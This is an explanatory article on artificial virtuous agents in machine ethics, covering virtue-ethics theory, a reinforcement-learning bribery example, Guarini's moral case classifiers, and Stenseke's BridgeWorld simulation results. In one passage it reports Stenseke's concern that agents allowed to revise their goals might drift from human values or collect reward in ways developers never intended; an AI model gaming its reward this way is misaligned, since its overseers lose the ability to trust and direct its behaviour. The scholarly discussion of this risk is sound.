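# Artificial virtuous agents: implementations in reinforcement learning and logic

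## What would a program have to do to count as virtuous?

An artificial virtuous agent is a computer program designed to act from something like a character trait, such as honesty or courage, instead of following a list of rules or calculating which action has the best results. Work on such programs belongs to machine ethics, the field that studies how to make autonomous machines behave ethically. Most machine ethicists have built on moral theories centred on either duties or consequences. A small group has turned to virtue ethics, which in the West goes back to Aristotle and has counterparts in Confucian, Buddhist and Hindu thought. Most of their systems are small learning programs that act in simulated worlds, and a few are written in formal logic. People disagree about whether any of these systems has a virtue or only behaves as if it had one.

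### One bribe, three theories

Suppose a clerk in a licensing office is about to turn down an application to open a restaurant because the kitchen is unsafe. The applicant slides an envelope of money across the desk. The clerk pushes it back and rejects the application. Nearly every moral theorist would approve, but for different reasons.

For a consequentialist, whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are. On this view, refusing the money was right because it did more good than taking it would have. Nobody gets food poisoning, and the public can go on trusting the office. If the kitchen were safe, nobody would ever find out and the clerk's daughter needed an operation, taking the money might be right.

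A deontologist judges acts by duties. Officials have a duty not to sell their decisions, and the daughter's operation does not change that. Deontologists also care about the clerk's intentions. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the systems built up to then, describes a man who tries to deceive a woman about the shortest way to work but tells her the truth because he is misinformed himself. A Kantian would still condemn him for trying to deceive her.

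A virtue ethicist starts with the clerk's character. For her, refusing was good because an honest person would refuse in that position, and it showed his honesty. So she wants to know more about him than one refusal can reveal. A clerk who refuses because he suspects the applicant is an undercover policeman has kept the rule and produced the good result, but he is no more honest than before.

### The vocabulary of virtue

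A disposition is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. Virtues are demanding dispositions because they involve perception and feeling as well as action. For example, an honest clerk who is offered an "express processing fee" notices that it is a bribe, feels little temptation to take it, and turns it down. Programmers have had to represent traits more simply, usually as a weight in a network, a probability of choosing some action, or a rule.

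Aristotle placed each virtue between a vice of deficiency and a vice of excess. Courage lies between cowardice and recklessness, and generosity between meanness and wastefulness. This golden mean varies from person to person, so it is not simply the halfway point. In Aristotle's example, if ten pounds of food is too much and two too little, a trainer will not automatically prescribe six, which may be too little for a champion wrestler and too much for a beginner. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to search and rescue, where a robot's artificial bravery would be a disposition to find the balance between risky and safe choices. In a burning building, that balance presumably depends on the fire and the number of people inside, so a single stored number for bravery could not determine it.

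Finding the mean in a particular case takes practical wisdom (*phronesis* in Greek), the ability to see what a situation calls for, which comes from experience. *Artificial virtuous agents* (Stenseke, 2021) points out that a child and an adult may mean equally well, but the child often does not know how to bring about what it intends. Following the philosopher Julia Annas, Stenseke compares practical wisdom to skills such as farming or playing the piano, which people acquire through intelligent practice. Practical wisdom lets the clerk distinguish the envelope from the cake that a grateful applicant brings a week after getting her permit.

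Aristotle tied the virtues to eudaimonia, usually translated as flourishing or happiness. Stenseke explains this connection through function. A knife's virtues are sharpness and durability because they let it cut well, and a person's virtues are the qualities that let them live well. He concludes that a companion robot for old people and a self-driving car should not have the same virtues, because they do different work.

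Eudaimonists, following Aristotle, hold that a trait is a virtue because people need it to flourish. Exemplarists start with exemplars, the people whose conduct others admire. In Linda Zagzebski's version, admiration identifies these people, and studying them shows which traits are virtues. A programmer building a eudaimonist system needs some account of flourishing, which some systems represent as a number for the program to increase. An exemplarist system instead needs an exemplar for the program to copy.

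Representing flourishing (eudaimonia) as a number is risky. Vishwanath and Bøhn themselves stress that a virtuous person does not practise the virtues for the sake of eudaimonia, since the two are aspects of the same thing. Critics can object that a program built to increase a quantity is really consequentialist, whatever the quantity is called.

### Aristotle's test

In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (book II, chapter 4), Aristotle says that people become just by doing just acts, yet it seems that anyone who does just acts must already be just. He replies that someone can produce a grammatical sentence by luck, or because a teacher dictates it, without knowing grammar. Similarly, a beginner can do what a just person would do without doing it in the way a just person does.

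He then separates virtue from craft. To judge a shoemaker's work it is enough to look at the shoe. To judge whether someone acted virtuously, one has to look at the person too, who must meet three conditions:

1. The person knows what he or she is doing.
2. The person chooses the act, and chooses it for its own sake.
3. The act comes from a firm and unchanging character.

A clerk who hands back a bribe because he thinks the envelope is lost property fails the knowledge condition, since he doesn't know he is refusing a bribe. A clerk who hands it back because he suspects a police trap fails the choice condition, since he refuses out of fear of being caught. A clerk who refuses fifty pounds today but would take five hundred tomorrow lacks the firm character that virtue requires.

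Applied strictly, these conditions probably rule out every program in this literature. Stenseke concedes that to cultivate courage or fairness, a person has to relate them to her own experience and motivations, and that no AI system had such experience. He also held in 2021 that no AI system could grasp rich contexts, though language models have since made that judgement partly outdated. He concludes that artificial virtue is feasible only if its builders stop trying to capture the full human depth of virtue ethics.

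In the 2022 paper, Vishwanath and colleagues openly set a lower standard. Their agents need no emotions, consciousness or moral agency, and designers may define each virtue to suit the application. They also place these agents on a scale by the philosopher James Moor. The scale starts with machines that merely have ethical effects, followed by "implicit" ethical agents, which have safety designed in, then "explicit" ones, which use ethical knowledge or reasoning, and finally full ethical agents such as human beings. They grant that Moor would probably call their agent implicit, but they call it explicit because it can learn to become moral from experience. That reason is weak because, as Tolmeijer and colleagues describe the scale, an explicit agent has moral premises in its programming or reasoning that can be identified, and learning alone does not put them there.

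The lower standard can still follow Aristotle's three conditions. For a program, knowledge means that its action depends on the morally relevant features of the case. Choosing the act for its own sake means that honesty is not merely a means to some unrelated payoff. A firm character means that virtuous behaviour persists when incentives, partners or contexts shift, which Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, treat as the hallmark of virtue. Counting good deeds cannot establish that a program meets any of these conditions. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that, for both people and machines, even a series of apparently virtuous acts proves little until the reasons behind them are clear.

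### Learning from reward

Most of these programs use reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The clerk's job can be modelled with two states, "employed" and "dismissed". Each day in the employed state, an applicant offers a bribe, which the agent can refuse or accept. Refusing earns a reward of 1, the day's wage, and the agent stays employed. Accepting earns 3, the wage plus a bribe of 2, but with probability *p* the office finds out. If it does, the agent moves to the dismissed state the next day and earns 0 from then on.

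A policy is the mapping from states to actions, or to probabilities of actions, that the agent has learned. To compare policies one adds up the rewards over time and counts later rewards for less. The result is the discounted return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is today's reward, r₁ is tomorrow's, and so on. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is at least 0 and less than 1. Ghasemi and Crowley give the standard objective as the expected value of this sum, meaning its average over all possible chance outcomes.

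If γ = 0.9, always refusing returns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The value V of always accepting satisfies V = 3 + 0.9(1 − *p*)V, because the agent gets 3 today and, if nobody catches it, faces the same prospect tomorrow. So V = 3 / (0.1 + 0.9*p*). Refusing is better if the office catches half of all bribes, since V is then about 5.5, but accepting is better if it catches only one in ten, which raises V to about 15.8. The two policies are equally good at *p* = 2/9, or about 22 per cent.

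The agent has to estimate these sums from experience. In Q-learning, a common method, it keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run return for each action in each state, tries actions, and adjusts the estimates based on the rewards that follow. Where there are too many states for a table, a neural network produces the estimates (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*).

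In an office with strict auditors, the table comes to favour refusing bribes, and an observer would see a clerk who never takes one. But nothing in this agent distinguishes a bribe from any other risky source of income, because the agent receives only the numbers, not the description of the example in which the word "bribe" occurs.

### Reasoning from statements

A logic-based agent uses a reasoning program to derive conclusions from facts and rules that a programmer writes in a formal language. Given the rule "accepting payment for a permit is forbidden" and the fact "this envelope is payment for a permit", it derives that accepting the envelope is forbidden and rules that action out. Tolmeijer and colleagues list several kinds of logic in use. Deontic logic expresses norms such as obligations, non-monotonic logic lets the agent withdraw a conclusion when new information conflicts with it,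 and the event calculus is used to reason about events. A purely deductive system typically learns nothing, but a person can read its derivation line by line and sometimes prove that the system meets its specification. *Metanormative Theory for RL Based Moral Agents* describes machine ethics as a field that logic-based methods have dominated.

### How many such systems exist

For a long time there were almost no artificial virtuous agents. Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines, and had two philosophers and a computer scientist sort them by moral theory. Their table lists fifteen deontological entries and nine consequentialist ones, but none based on virtue ethics alone. The closest was a 2017 design by Howard and Muntean, which combined virtue ethics with particularism, the view that no general principle covers every case. A year after the survey, Stenseke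 identified only a handful of articles explicitly about building artificial virtuous agents, and said that none gave implementation details.

The 2024 review by Vishwanath and colleagues covers only reinforcement learning. They searched seven databases for work published before 4 January 2024, got 605 hits, and kept 62 papers according to their introduction or 48 according to their section on selection. Their table lists four references under virtue ethics, twelve each under consequentialism and deontology, and thirteen under values taken from human experts. One of the four virtue ethics references is to a well-known paper on explaining the predictions of classifiers, apparently a mistake for the neighbouring entry in the bibliography, Ribeiro and Da Silva's *Machine Ethics and the Architecture of Virtue*. The table also omits a 2022 simulation study by Stenseke that appears elsewhere in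 the review.

The totals for the rival theories are also uncertain, because most of the papers do not state an ethical theory and the reviewers assigned one. They classified a system that encoded norms as deontological, even if it then maximised a utility function, and classified a paper that mentioned no rules or norms as consequentialist.

The latest survey, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, reports a rise in virtuous agents and lists seven varied virtue-based works, without claiming to be exhaustive. One is a dataset for training language models to recognise character traits in short scenarios. Another is a controller for automated vehicles in which the vehicle's role sets the penalty for breaking a rule, so that an ambulance with a dying patient may run a red light. Tolmeijer and colleagues had classified the same controller as "configurable ethics",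 meaning a framework that can use any theory the user chooses. All of these surveys find few virtue-based systems, though the exact number depends on how virtue is defined.

### Why so few

The usual explanation is that virtues are hard to codify, and all three surveys include some version of it. A duty looks much like an if-then statement in a program, and maximising good outcomes looks much like what a learning algorithm already does, but a virtue such as honesty looks like neither.

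According to Stenseke, part of the difficulty is that words such as "courage" and "fairness" are what philosophers call thick concepts. They describe and evaluate at once, and applying them requires interpreting motives and context. Critics of virtue ethics have long complained that it gives people no decision procedure either. Its advice in a dilemma is to do what a virtuous person would do, which is little help to someone who does not already know what that is.

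Stenseke rejects the argument, which some have made, that virtue is not computable because computers follow rules and virtuous people do not. The argument seems hasty, since a trained neural network follows rules of arithmetic, and none of these has to be a moral rule, such as one about bribes.

Programming virtue may also not be worth the effort. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite the view that every trait has a principle that expresses it, so a programmer could write down the principle instead. For the clerk, the principle might be "accept nothing from applicants". That forbids the cake as well as the envelope, and each exception added to allow gifts like the cake makes the rule longer.

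The difficulty of codifying virtue explains less than it seems to, because well-being is also hard to codify, and consequentialist programmers still used crude substitutes for it, such as the number of people who survive an accident. Builders of virtuous agents have similarly used substitutes for virtue, and the choice of substitute matters in each case. Four questions help identify it.

1. *What does the training signal measure?* For the clerk agent it is money. Other designers reward acts that they have labelled honest, or the survival of a group, or resemblance to an exemplar. Only some of these signals have anything to do with choosing an act for its own sake. Where a logic-based agent does no training, the question applies to what its rules take as their starting point.

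2. *What produces the action at run time?* It may be the highest entry in a table, a weight with the name "courage", or a derivation from a rule. If one could rename the weight "appetite" and the program would run exactly as before, the name is no evidence of courage.

3. *What counts as success?* An experimenter who reports only total reward or survival rates is judging the shoe and not the shoemaker. The comparison matters too. In their 2024 review Vishwanath and colleagues found that researchers generally compared their ethical agents with baselines that had no ethics at all. A win over such a baseline shows that the ethical component did something. It does not show that a virtue did better than a plain rule would have.

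4. *What happens when incentives change?* Ghasemi and Crowley propose flipping an agent's incentives or swapping its partners, to see whether the disposition survives. If the auditors grow lax and *p* falls below 2/9, the clerk agent learns to take bribes. With its learning switched off it would go on refusing, but from inertia. A designer could subtract a penalty of 1.5 for each bribe accepted, which lowers the switching point from 22 per cent to about 6. A penalty above 2 makes refusal the best policy however lax the auditors are, until an applicant offers more than the penalty takes away.

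## Can virtues be built as neural networks that learn from experience?

The clerk agent's table has one entry for accepting bribes and one for refusing them, but neither corresponds to honesty. Several writers have hoped that a neural network could supply a trait like honesty. An artificial neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the desired outputs for its examples, without anyone having to write a rule that links the examples to the outputs.

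The hope of building virtues as neural networks comes from connectionism, the theory that such networks can explain how minds work. Stenseke explains that several authors think connectionism suits virtue ethics because both emphasise learning and allow for context without general rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* suggests that Aristotle might count as the "forefather" of particularism, partly because he held that judging a case depends on perception.

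The comparison between practical wisdom and skill also seems to favor learning from experience. *Rules*, an essay on neural models of moral knowledge, notes that it is hard to write down rules that would turn someone into a good pianist or chess player. But Aristotle saw a limit to the comparison. A pianist can play a wrong note on purpose and still be a good pianist, whereas someone who is cruel on purpose is not kind. A network might therefore learn the skill without having the virtue.

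### Jack and Jill

The earliest of these networks came out of a dispute about moral principles. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, a particularist, rejects moral principles of every kind. When critics asked how people could learn right from wrong without them, he suggested in 1999 that neural networks might show how. Guarini (2006) tried out this suggestion in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*.

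In *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, Wallach (2007) describes how Guarini trained a network on 22 short cases, each labeled with a verdict. For example, Jack killing Jill was permissible if innocent lives were saved, but not if Jack made a lot of money. The network then classified another 38 cases fairly well, though Wallach gives no percentage. But it could become biased against men or women unless Jack and Jill did exactly the same things in the training cases. A network with such a bias fails even the modest version of Aristotle's knowledge condition, because its verdicts depend on something morally irrelevant.

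In 2013 Guarini described a later version, the Moral Case Classifier, which takes in a case one phrase at a time. Eight input units receive the current phrase and 24 hidden units process it. Another 24 units store a copy of the hidden values, so the network processes "kills" together with information retained from "Jill". A single output unit learns to give 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones. The cases combine two people, two acts (killing and allowing to die), six motives and eight consequences. Guarini used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing. He found that networks learned much faster if they had to classify each case as it unfolded, instead of only at the end, and some learned only this way.

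The results only partly support Dancy's view. In Guarini's statistical plot of the network's hidden values, permissible and impermissible cases separated neatly along one dimension. He argues that this structure is best described by "contributory standards", such as the standard that killing always counts against an act, though self-defence can outweigh it. The network contains no exceptionless rule, but it has regularities that closely resemble moral principles.

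Guarini also concluded in 2006 that reclassification, which means revising a verdict already reached, was more of a problem than classification. Wallach adds that the network could not derive a principle or give a reason for its verdicts.

Even a perfect classifier of this type would not be virtuous, because it only classifies cases and does not act. A clerk can correctly identify bribery and still take bribes. Guarini also supplied the verdicts used to train the network, so a high score would mean that its verdicts matched his own.

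### Evolving a set of virtues

In *Artificial Moral Cognition* (2017), Howard and Muntean tied this approach to virtue ethics. They proposed an agent that would find moral patterns in data about human behavior. They treated virtues as dispositions that the agent refines by learning.

Howard and Muntean wanted to combine neural networks with an evolutionary algorithm that would vary the networks' weights, structure and learning rules. Such an algorithm starts with a set of random networks and scores each one's fitness. It keeps the fittest, produces offspring by mixing and slightly altering them, and repeats the process. The result would be an agent with "a minimal and optimal set of virtues" that could solve enough moral problems.

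They ran a much smaller example, taken from the ecologist Garrett Hardin's image of a crowded lifeboat. The network receives data about a human actor's situation and conduct, which can include a flag for a bad intention, such as taking a bribe. According to the notes to *Artificial Moral Cognition*, these intentions are "just data" and don't correspond to any internal function of the agent. So the network might learn to classify selling a lifeboat seat as wrong, but it never has to decide whether to take a bribe itself.

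According to the notes, the model uses only supervised learning, which means it learns from labelled examples. A companion paper from 2016, *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)*, describes an agent that learns to classify actions as right, wrong or neutral, and argues that evolving networks would be a promising way to build it.

Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, makes several objections:

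- *The search is unbounded.* Evolving the weights, structure and learning rules together means searching a space with infinitely many dimensions. In his 2021 paper Stenseke says this would take infinite computing power. That seems too strong, because evolutionary methods never search the whole space. One of them, NEAT, which Howard and Muntean discuss as an extension, starts with small networks and adds units gradually. Stenseke grants that such methods have had promising results in well-defined environments.

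- *The fitness measure is unclear.* This is more serious. The algorithm needs a number that ranks one network as more virtuous than another. If the number measures agreement with human labels, evolution will select networks that predict the labels. If it counts moral problems solved, somebody first has to decide what a solution is. Stenseke adds that excellent agents might not emerge even with unlimited computing power.

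- *The results are fragmentary.* Stenseke says that Howard and Muntean give only partial results, from networks that learned to spot anomalies in moral data, and leave out crucial details of the implementation. Their own abstract says that they assess the lifeboat example and the NEAT extension "briefly", although they offer their code and data on request.

### One network per virtue

Stenseke's own design, published in 2021, keeps the learning networks but replaces the unclear fitness measure with an explicit target. The design was a blueprint, and he first tested a version of it a year later in a simulated world called BridgeWorld.

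The target has two parts. The e-type (short for "eudaimonic type") is what the agent strives for, and the e-value is how much of it the agent has obtained. If the e-type is a preference for praise over blame, praise raises the e-value and blame lowers it. If the e-type concerns food, a selfish agent would try to have as much as possible, and a selfless one would try to give it away. Anything can be an e-type if the program can measure it and the agent's actions can change it.

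Each virtue is a network that turns an input into an action. The simplest is a single unit, a perceptron, which acts if

w × x + b > 0

where x is the input, w is a weight and b is a constant known as the bias. Feedback changes the weight. Stenseke puts courage on a scale from −1 to +1, and an agent with a positive weight will try to help someone in danger even at some risk to itself. He compares the tuning of this weight to Aristotle's golden mean. The perceptron is better than a bare stored number for bravery, because its output also depends on the situation. A larger network could take in more detail and choose among more actions.

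Virtues can conflict, as when it would be honest to tell someone a painful truth but compassionate to keep quiet. Stenseke's solutions include acting on the virtue with the stronger weight, ranking the virtues in advance, and training the agent to recognise which virtue a case calls for. He doesn't think the problem threatens the project, but it looks serious for the first two solutions. An agent that always ranked honesty above compassion would tell people every painful truth it knew.

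### A call for help

Stenseke illustrates the design with an agent that encounters someone in need of help. Suppose the agent is a beach patrol robot, its e-type is praise, and a swimmer shouts for help. The numbers below are only for illustration, but the steps are Stenseke's.

1. *Input network.* This network classifies the shout as a situation that calls for courage and passes it to the courage network. It learned to do so from scenarios that people had labelled.

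2. *Virtue network.* The courage network is a perceptron with a weight of 1 for the swimmer's need, a weight of −1 for the risk, and a bias of −0.1. The need is 0.9 and the risk is 0.6, so the total is 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.2. This is above zero, so the output is "help".

3. *Action.* The robot swims out and brings the swimmer back.

4. *Outcome network.* The swimmer thanks the robot. Another network, also trained on labelled examples, classifies this reaction as praise.

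5. *Eudaimonic reward.* The e-value has gone up, so the reward function sends positive feedback.

6. *Learning system.* The learning system reinforces the courage network, say by raising the bias to 0. Before the rescue, the robot would have helped a swimmer in this much need at any risk below 0.8. Now it would do so at any risk below 0.9.

If the swimmer had drowned and the crowd had blamed the robot, the same decision would have made it more timid. In Stenseke's model, an agent takes another as an exemplar if the other has the same e-type and a higher e-value. He suggests adding a condition to exclude agents that have merely been lucky, but the reward step has no such condition. Luck may even out over many rescues, but a consistent bias in the feedback will not. If the crowd always cheers bold rescues, including pointless ones, the robot will learn to be reckless.

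Very bad feedback might also mean that the input network chose the wrong virtue, for example if the shout came from a thief luring the robot away from the lockers. Stenseke suggests that the learning system could then correct the input network as well.

### Practical wisdom as a weight update

Stenseke broadly defines practical wisdom as whatever an agent learns from experience. It includes understanding the situation, understanding the outcome and performing the virtuous action. In the robot, the first two are implemented as classifiers, and the third improves through a weight update.

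This captures part of what Aristotle meant, since a robot that has carried out a hundred rescues should judge the next one better. But the classifiers learn from human labels. If the clerk were built this way, the people who labelled the training scenarios would already have distinguished the cake from the envelope. The network might usefully extend their judgement to new cases, but only if their labels were good.

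The weight update raises a different problem, because it only makes the agent better at reaching a goal it already has. Aristotle called that ability cleverness, and he thought it could serve bad goals as well as good ones. Stenseke makes a similar distinction between learning which actions lead to something good and learning what is good in itself, and his architecture mostly does the first.

He considers letting agents revise their e-types, but he is wary because an agent might drift away from human values or find a way to collect reward that its developers never intended. It is also hard to see how an agent could use its present values to decide that it ought to have different ones. He illustrates this with a woman called Ewa, who pursues fame and fortune until a wise elder persuades her that she is neglecting love and friendship, even though, by her old values, the elder is wrong.

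The human developer chooses the e-type, as Stenseke acknowledges. He deliberately says little about what it should be, partly because agents in different roles may need different ones. But he defines virtues as the traits an agent needs in order to function well in light of its eudaimonia. The selfish agent in his own example raises its e-value by begging or stealing, so by this definition a talent for theft would be one of its virtues. To rule this out, the developer has to choose a good e-type, and can't use the design's theory of virtue to make that choice.

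### Whatever does the job

Functionalism offers the best defence of these designs. Functionalists identify a thing by what it does, whatever it is made of. A mechanical pump that keeps a patient's blood circulating does the job of a heart, though it contains no muscle. Moral functionalism, which Howard and Muntean adapt from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, similarly treats moral properties as whatever fills a certain role. If a network responds to danger as courage does, leads to the right sort of conduct and improves with practice, then on this view the network is courage, and it makes no sense to ask whether it "really" is.

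This also answers the worry about names. Calling the courage network "appetite" would change nothing, because it would still receive dangerous situations and produce measured rescues. The same point is a good reply to the objection that a network can't have virtues because it only does arithmetic.

But functionalists still have to say what the role includes. On the usual understanding, a brave person stays brave when nobody is watching. Only praise reinforces the patrol robot's courage, and if brave rescues began to attract blame, the robot would unlearn them. A critic can therefore accept functionalism and still deny that the robot is brave, without appealing to consciousness. Functionalism doesn't favour virtue ethics either, since, according to the notes to *Artificial Moral Cognition*, it is also compatible with theories based on rules, utility or rights.

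Stenseke anticipates the charge that his model is "consequentialism with an extra layer". He replies that a form of consequentialism drives the learning, but the agent's virtues produce its actions. That is true of the patrol robot, which does not compare outcomes before it swims out, but it is equally true of a network trained to place advertisements, if that network acts on its input without planning ahead. Stenseke's design differs in being divided into virtues, with one network for danger and another for honesty. One could test whether this division affects conduct by training a single undivided network with the same e-type and comparing how the two agents behave.

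## What did simulated agents learn when they had to share food and rescue each other?

In 2022 Stenseke tested his design in BridgeWorld, a simulation of 100 agents that needed one another's help to avoid starving or drowning. Agents that learned from praise came to help so readily that they died almost as often as agents that learned nothing. The population with the fewest deaths learned from another reward, which Stenseke names but doesn't define in the paper.

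### A day in BridgeWorld

The agents live on a central island. Four bridges connect it to outer islands, and food grows on only one of these at a time, moving every four days. Each day is one cycle of the program and goes as follows:

1. *Asking.* An agent that doesn't know where the food is can ask a random other agent, except on the day the food moves.
2. *Crossing.* Every agent crosses a bridge, guessing which one if it has to. On average, one crossing in ten ends in the water.
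3. *Rescue.* Agents that crossed the same bridge that day can try to save the one that fell.
4. *Collecting.* Agents that reach the right island add 1.25 units of food to their reserves. The walk home is safe.
5. *Begging.* An agent can beg a random other agent for food.
6. *Eating.* Every agent eats 1 unit, and any agent with less than 1 unit left starves.

Agents start with 5 units and can store up to 10. Stenseke adjusted the value of the food and the risk of falling so that starvation and drowning would balance.

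Food is scarce even with perfect cooperation. If an agent guesses on the day the food moves and knows the location for the next three days, it finds food on 3.25 days out of four on average and collects 4.06 units, barely more than the 4 it eats. An agent that gets no directions and has to guess each day until it finds the right island gets food on fewer than two days out of four, so its reserve runs down. Directions to the wrong island are worse than none, because a guess has a one in four chance of being right.

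### Three virtues, three numbers

Each agent has three virtues, and each virtue is a single number from −1 (deficiency) to +1 (excess). Courage runs from cowardice to recklessness, generosity from selfishness to selflessness, and honesty from deceitfulness to truthfulness. The numbers determine how an agent responds to requests:

| Request | The agent helps if | Cost of helping |
|---|---|---|
| Directions to the food | honesty is above 0 and it knows the answer | none |
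| Rescue from the water | courage is above the stream level | risk of drowning |
| Food | generosity is above 0 | 1.25 units |

For each fall, the program draws a random stream level between −1 and +1, and higher levels are more dangerous. An agent with honesty below 0 gives wrong directions, whether or not it knows the right ones. The agents exchange no sentences, so words like "lie" and "beg" are labels for these moves.

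BridgeWorld leaves out the original blueprint's networks for classifying situations and outcomes. Each request goes straight to its own virtue, so an agent never has to decide whether a situation calls for courage or generosity. Stenseke acknowledges that this avoids the problem of conflicting virtues without solving it.

Of the agents' virtues, only courage behaves much like a golden mean. An agent with honesty of 0.1 tells the truth as often as one with 0.9. Moderate generosity values don't produce moderate giving either, since an agent with generosity of 0.1 gives food to every beggar, even if it will starve that evening. Stenseke notes that his honesty scale is unconventional, because Aristotle placed truthfulness between boasting and understatement. Stenseke also grants that some values may be "simply good".

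The situation is a tragedy of the commons, Hardin's term for cases in which people who each pursue their own interest ruin something they all depend on. Here, the agents all depend on mutual help. An agent gains nothing immediately by rescuing another or giving food away, but it may later need rescuing itself. Stenseke chose this setting because he drew on philosophers who see morality as a solution to problems of cooperation among self-interested individuals.

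### How the numbers change

The three numbers start at random. Whenever an agent responds to a request, the program checks whether the response raised or lowered the agent's e-value, its running score. It then moves the relevant virtue up or down by 0.1. What raises the e-value depends on the agent's e-type:

- *Selfish.* Refusing to rescue or to share raises the e-value, and helping lowers it. Giving directions has no effect, because it costs nothing. Stenseke includes this type for comparison and calls it a "rather inappropriate conception of eudaimonia".
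- *Praise/blame.* As in the blueprint, the agent seeks praise and avoids blame. Other agents praise those that tell the truth, attempt rescues and give food, and they blame those that don't.
- *Selfish/selfless.* This is the hybrid that the paper doesn't define.

The printed update rule depends on the sign of the virtue value, not on what the agent did. When the e-value rises, a positive virtue value goes up and a negative one goes down, and when the e-value falls, the reverse happens. This works for honesty and generosity, where the sign determines the action, but it can go wrong for courage. An agent with courage of −0.3 will still attempt a rescue in calm water, say at a stream level of −0.6. If others praise it, the rule lowers its courage to −0.4. The code may well avoid this, because the program also receives the action as an input. Even under the printed rule, praise and blame raise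 courage on average, because a timid agent refuses more often than it helps and each blamed refusal makes it bolder.

In some runs, agents also copy exemplars. The program pairs each agent with a random other agent, and if the other has the same e-type and a higher e-value, the first agent copies all three of the other's virtues.

A new agent replaces each one that dies, which keeps the population at 100. The new agent usually gets the average of two random agents' virtues, but has a 5 per cent chance of mutating and getting random virtues instead. Parents pass on their current virtues, so children inherit what their parents have learned. Agents that die early also have less chance to become parents, so the population evolves even if no agent learns anything.

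### How much courage is best?

BridgeWorld is simple enough to work out the best level of courage by hand. Suppose every agent on a bridge has the same courage, *c*, and one of them falls when the stream level is *L*. Another agent attempts a rescue if *L* is below *c*. The attempt succeeds with probability (1 − *L*)/2, so success is certain at *L* = −1, has an even chance at 0, and is impossible at +1. If the attempt fails, both agents drown.

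Refusing costs exactly one life. An attempt costs two lives with probability (1 + *L*)/2, or 1 + *L* lives on average. It therefore saves lives on average if *L* is below 0 and wastes them if *L* is above 0. Averaging over all stream levels gives

expected deaths per fall = (1 + *c*)²/4 + (1 − *c*)/2 = (3 + *c*²)/4

The first term in the middle expression counts deaths from failed attempts, and the second counts deaths from refusals. The total is 0.75 at *c* = 0 and rises to 1 at both extremes, so agents that attempt every rescue lose as many lives as agents that attempt none.

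The golden mean of courage in BridgeWorld is therefore 0, the halfway point, because a failed rescue kills both the rescuer and the drowning agent, and the chance of success falls evenly as the water rises. If a failed attempt killed the rescuer only half the time, the best threshold would be 1/3. If rescuers never drowned, it would be +1, and recklessness would be the best policy.

Every agent would be safer if all of them adopted the mean, which is a courage of 0. Each day, an agent has a 10 per cent chance of falling in. Its risk of drowning that day is therefore 10 per cent if nobody attempts rescues, but 7.5 per cent if everybody adopts the mean. An agent that accepted help and never gave it would face a risk of only 6.25 per cent, because others would take the risks for it, and the temptation to do this creates the tragedy of the commons.

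The calculation is less exact for a mixed group. The program checks the agents on the bridge one at a time, at the same stream level, until one attempts a rescue, so whether anyone tries depends on the boldest agent there. Among 25 agents with random courage, the boldest has a courage of about 0.92 on average. Such a group would lose about 0.96 lives per fall, nearly as many as a wholly reckless one, even though its average courage is 0, so average courage can understate how recklessly a population behaves.

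### Which populations survived?

Stenseke compared seven conditions, running each ten times for 1,000 cycles. All 100 agents in a run had the same e-type, except the no-learning agents, which had none. His death rate is the average number of deaths per cycle divided by five, only to make the graphs easier to read. The last column below gives the average before that division.

| Condition | Mean death rate | Standard deviation | Deaths per day |
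|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 2.452 | 0.508 | 12.3 |
| Selfish | 3.037 | 0.257 | 15.2 |
| Selfish, with exemplars | 4.076 | 0.913 | 20.4 |
| Praise/blame | 2.218 | 0.042 | 11.1 |
| Praise/blame, with exemplars | 2.286 | 0.075 | 11.4 |
| Selfish/selfless | 1.843 | 0.033 | 9.2 |
| Selfish/selfless, with exemplars | 1.803 | 0.026 | 9.0 |

The selfish populations did worst, since their members neither attempted rescues nor shared food. More surprisingly, praise and blame hardly beat no learning. The gap is 0.234, less than half the standard deviation of the no-learning runs, and with only ten runs of each it could well be due to chance. Praise and blame had a clearer effect on consistency, since the no-learning runs varied about twelve times as much. Some of those runs presumably went quite well and others badly.

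The no-learning agents were also a stronger baseline than their name suggests, since evolution had made them more cautious. In the run that Stenseke plotted, their average courage fell to −0.45 and their average generosity to −0.28, because the most self-sacrificing agents died before they could pass on their virtues.

About ten agents fall each day, and the rescue formula implies that about ten drown whether nobody attempts a rescue or everybody attempts every rescue. If selfish agents ended up at one extreme of courage and praised agents at the other, then on this rough estimate the praised agents' courage saved no lives on balance. They had about four fewer deaths per day than the selfish agents, and that difference must come mostly from food, through honest directions and sharing.

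But rescues could explain the gap between the praised agents and the selfish/selfless ones. Moving from complete recklessness to the mean would save up to 2.5 lives per day, and the selfish/selfless agents had 1.9 fewer deaths than the praised agents. Without a definition of their reward, it is hard to tell whether they achieved this by becoming moderately brave.

### Why praise leads to recklessness

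For example, an agent might already have the ideal courage of 0 when someone falls in at a stream level of −0.5. The agent attempts a rescue with a 75 per cent chance of success. It succeeds, others praise it, and its courage rises to 0.1. The next day, someone falls in at a level of 0.05. With a courage of 0, the agent would have stayed on the bridge, but now it dives in, although the rescue is slightly more likely to fail than succeed.

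Refusing a rescue doesn't lower an agent's courage. At a stream level of 0.9, an attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and will almost certainly kill both agents, but an agent that stays on the bridge still gets blamed as a coward, which makes it bolder. If the program updates courage according to the action, every praised rescue and every blamed refusal adds 0.1, and the agent goes from 0 to complete recklessness in ten decisions. Under the printed rule, courage changes more erratically but still moves towards recklessness.

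An agent doesn't learn caution from failure either, because it drowns when a rescue fails. Survivors therefore learn only from rescues that succeeded. Deaths remove some of the boldest agents, as they did without learning, but the rewards soon make their replacements reckless too.

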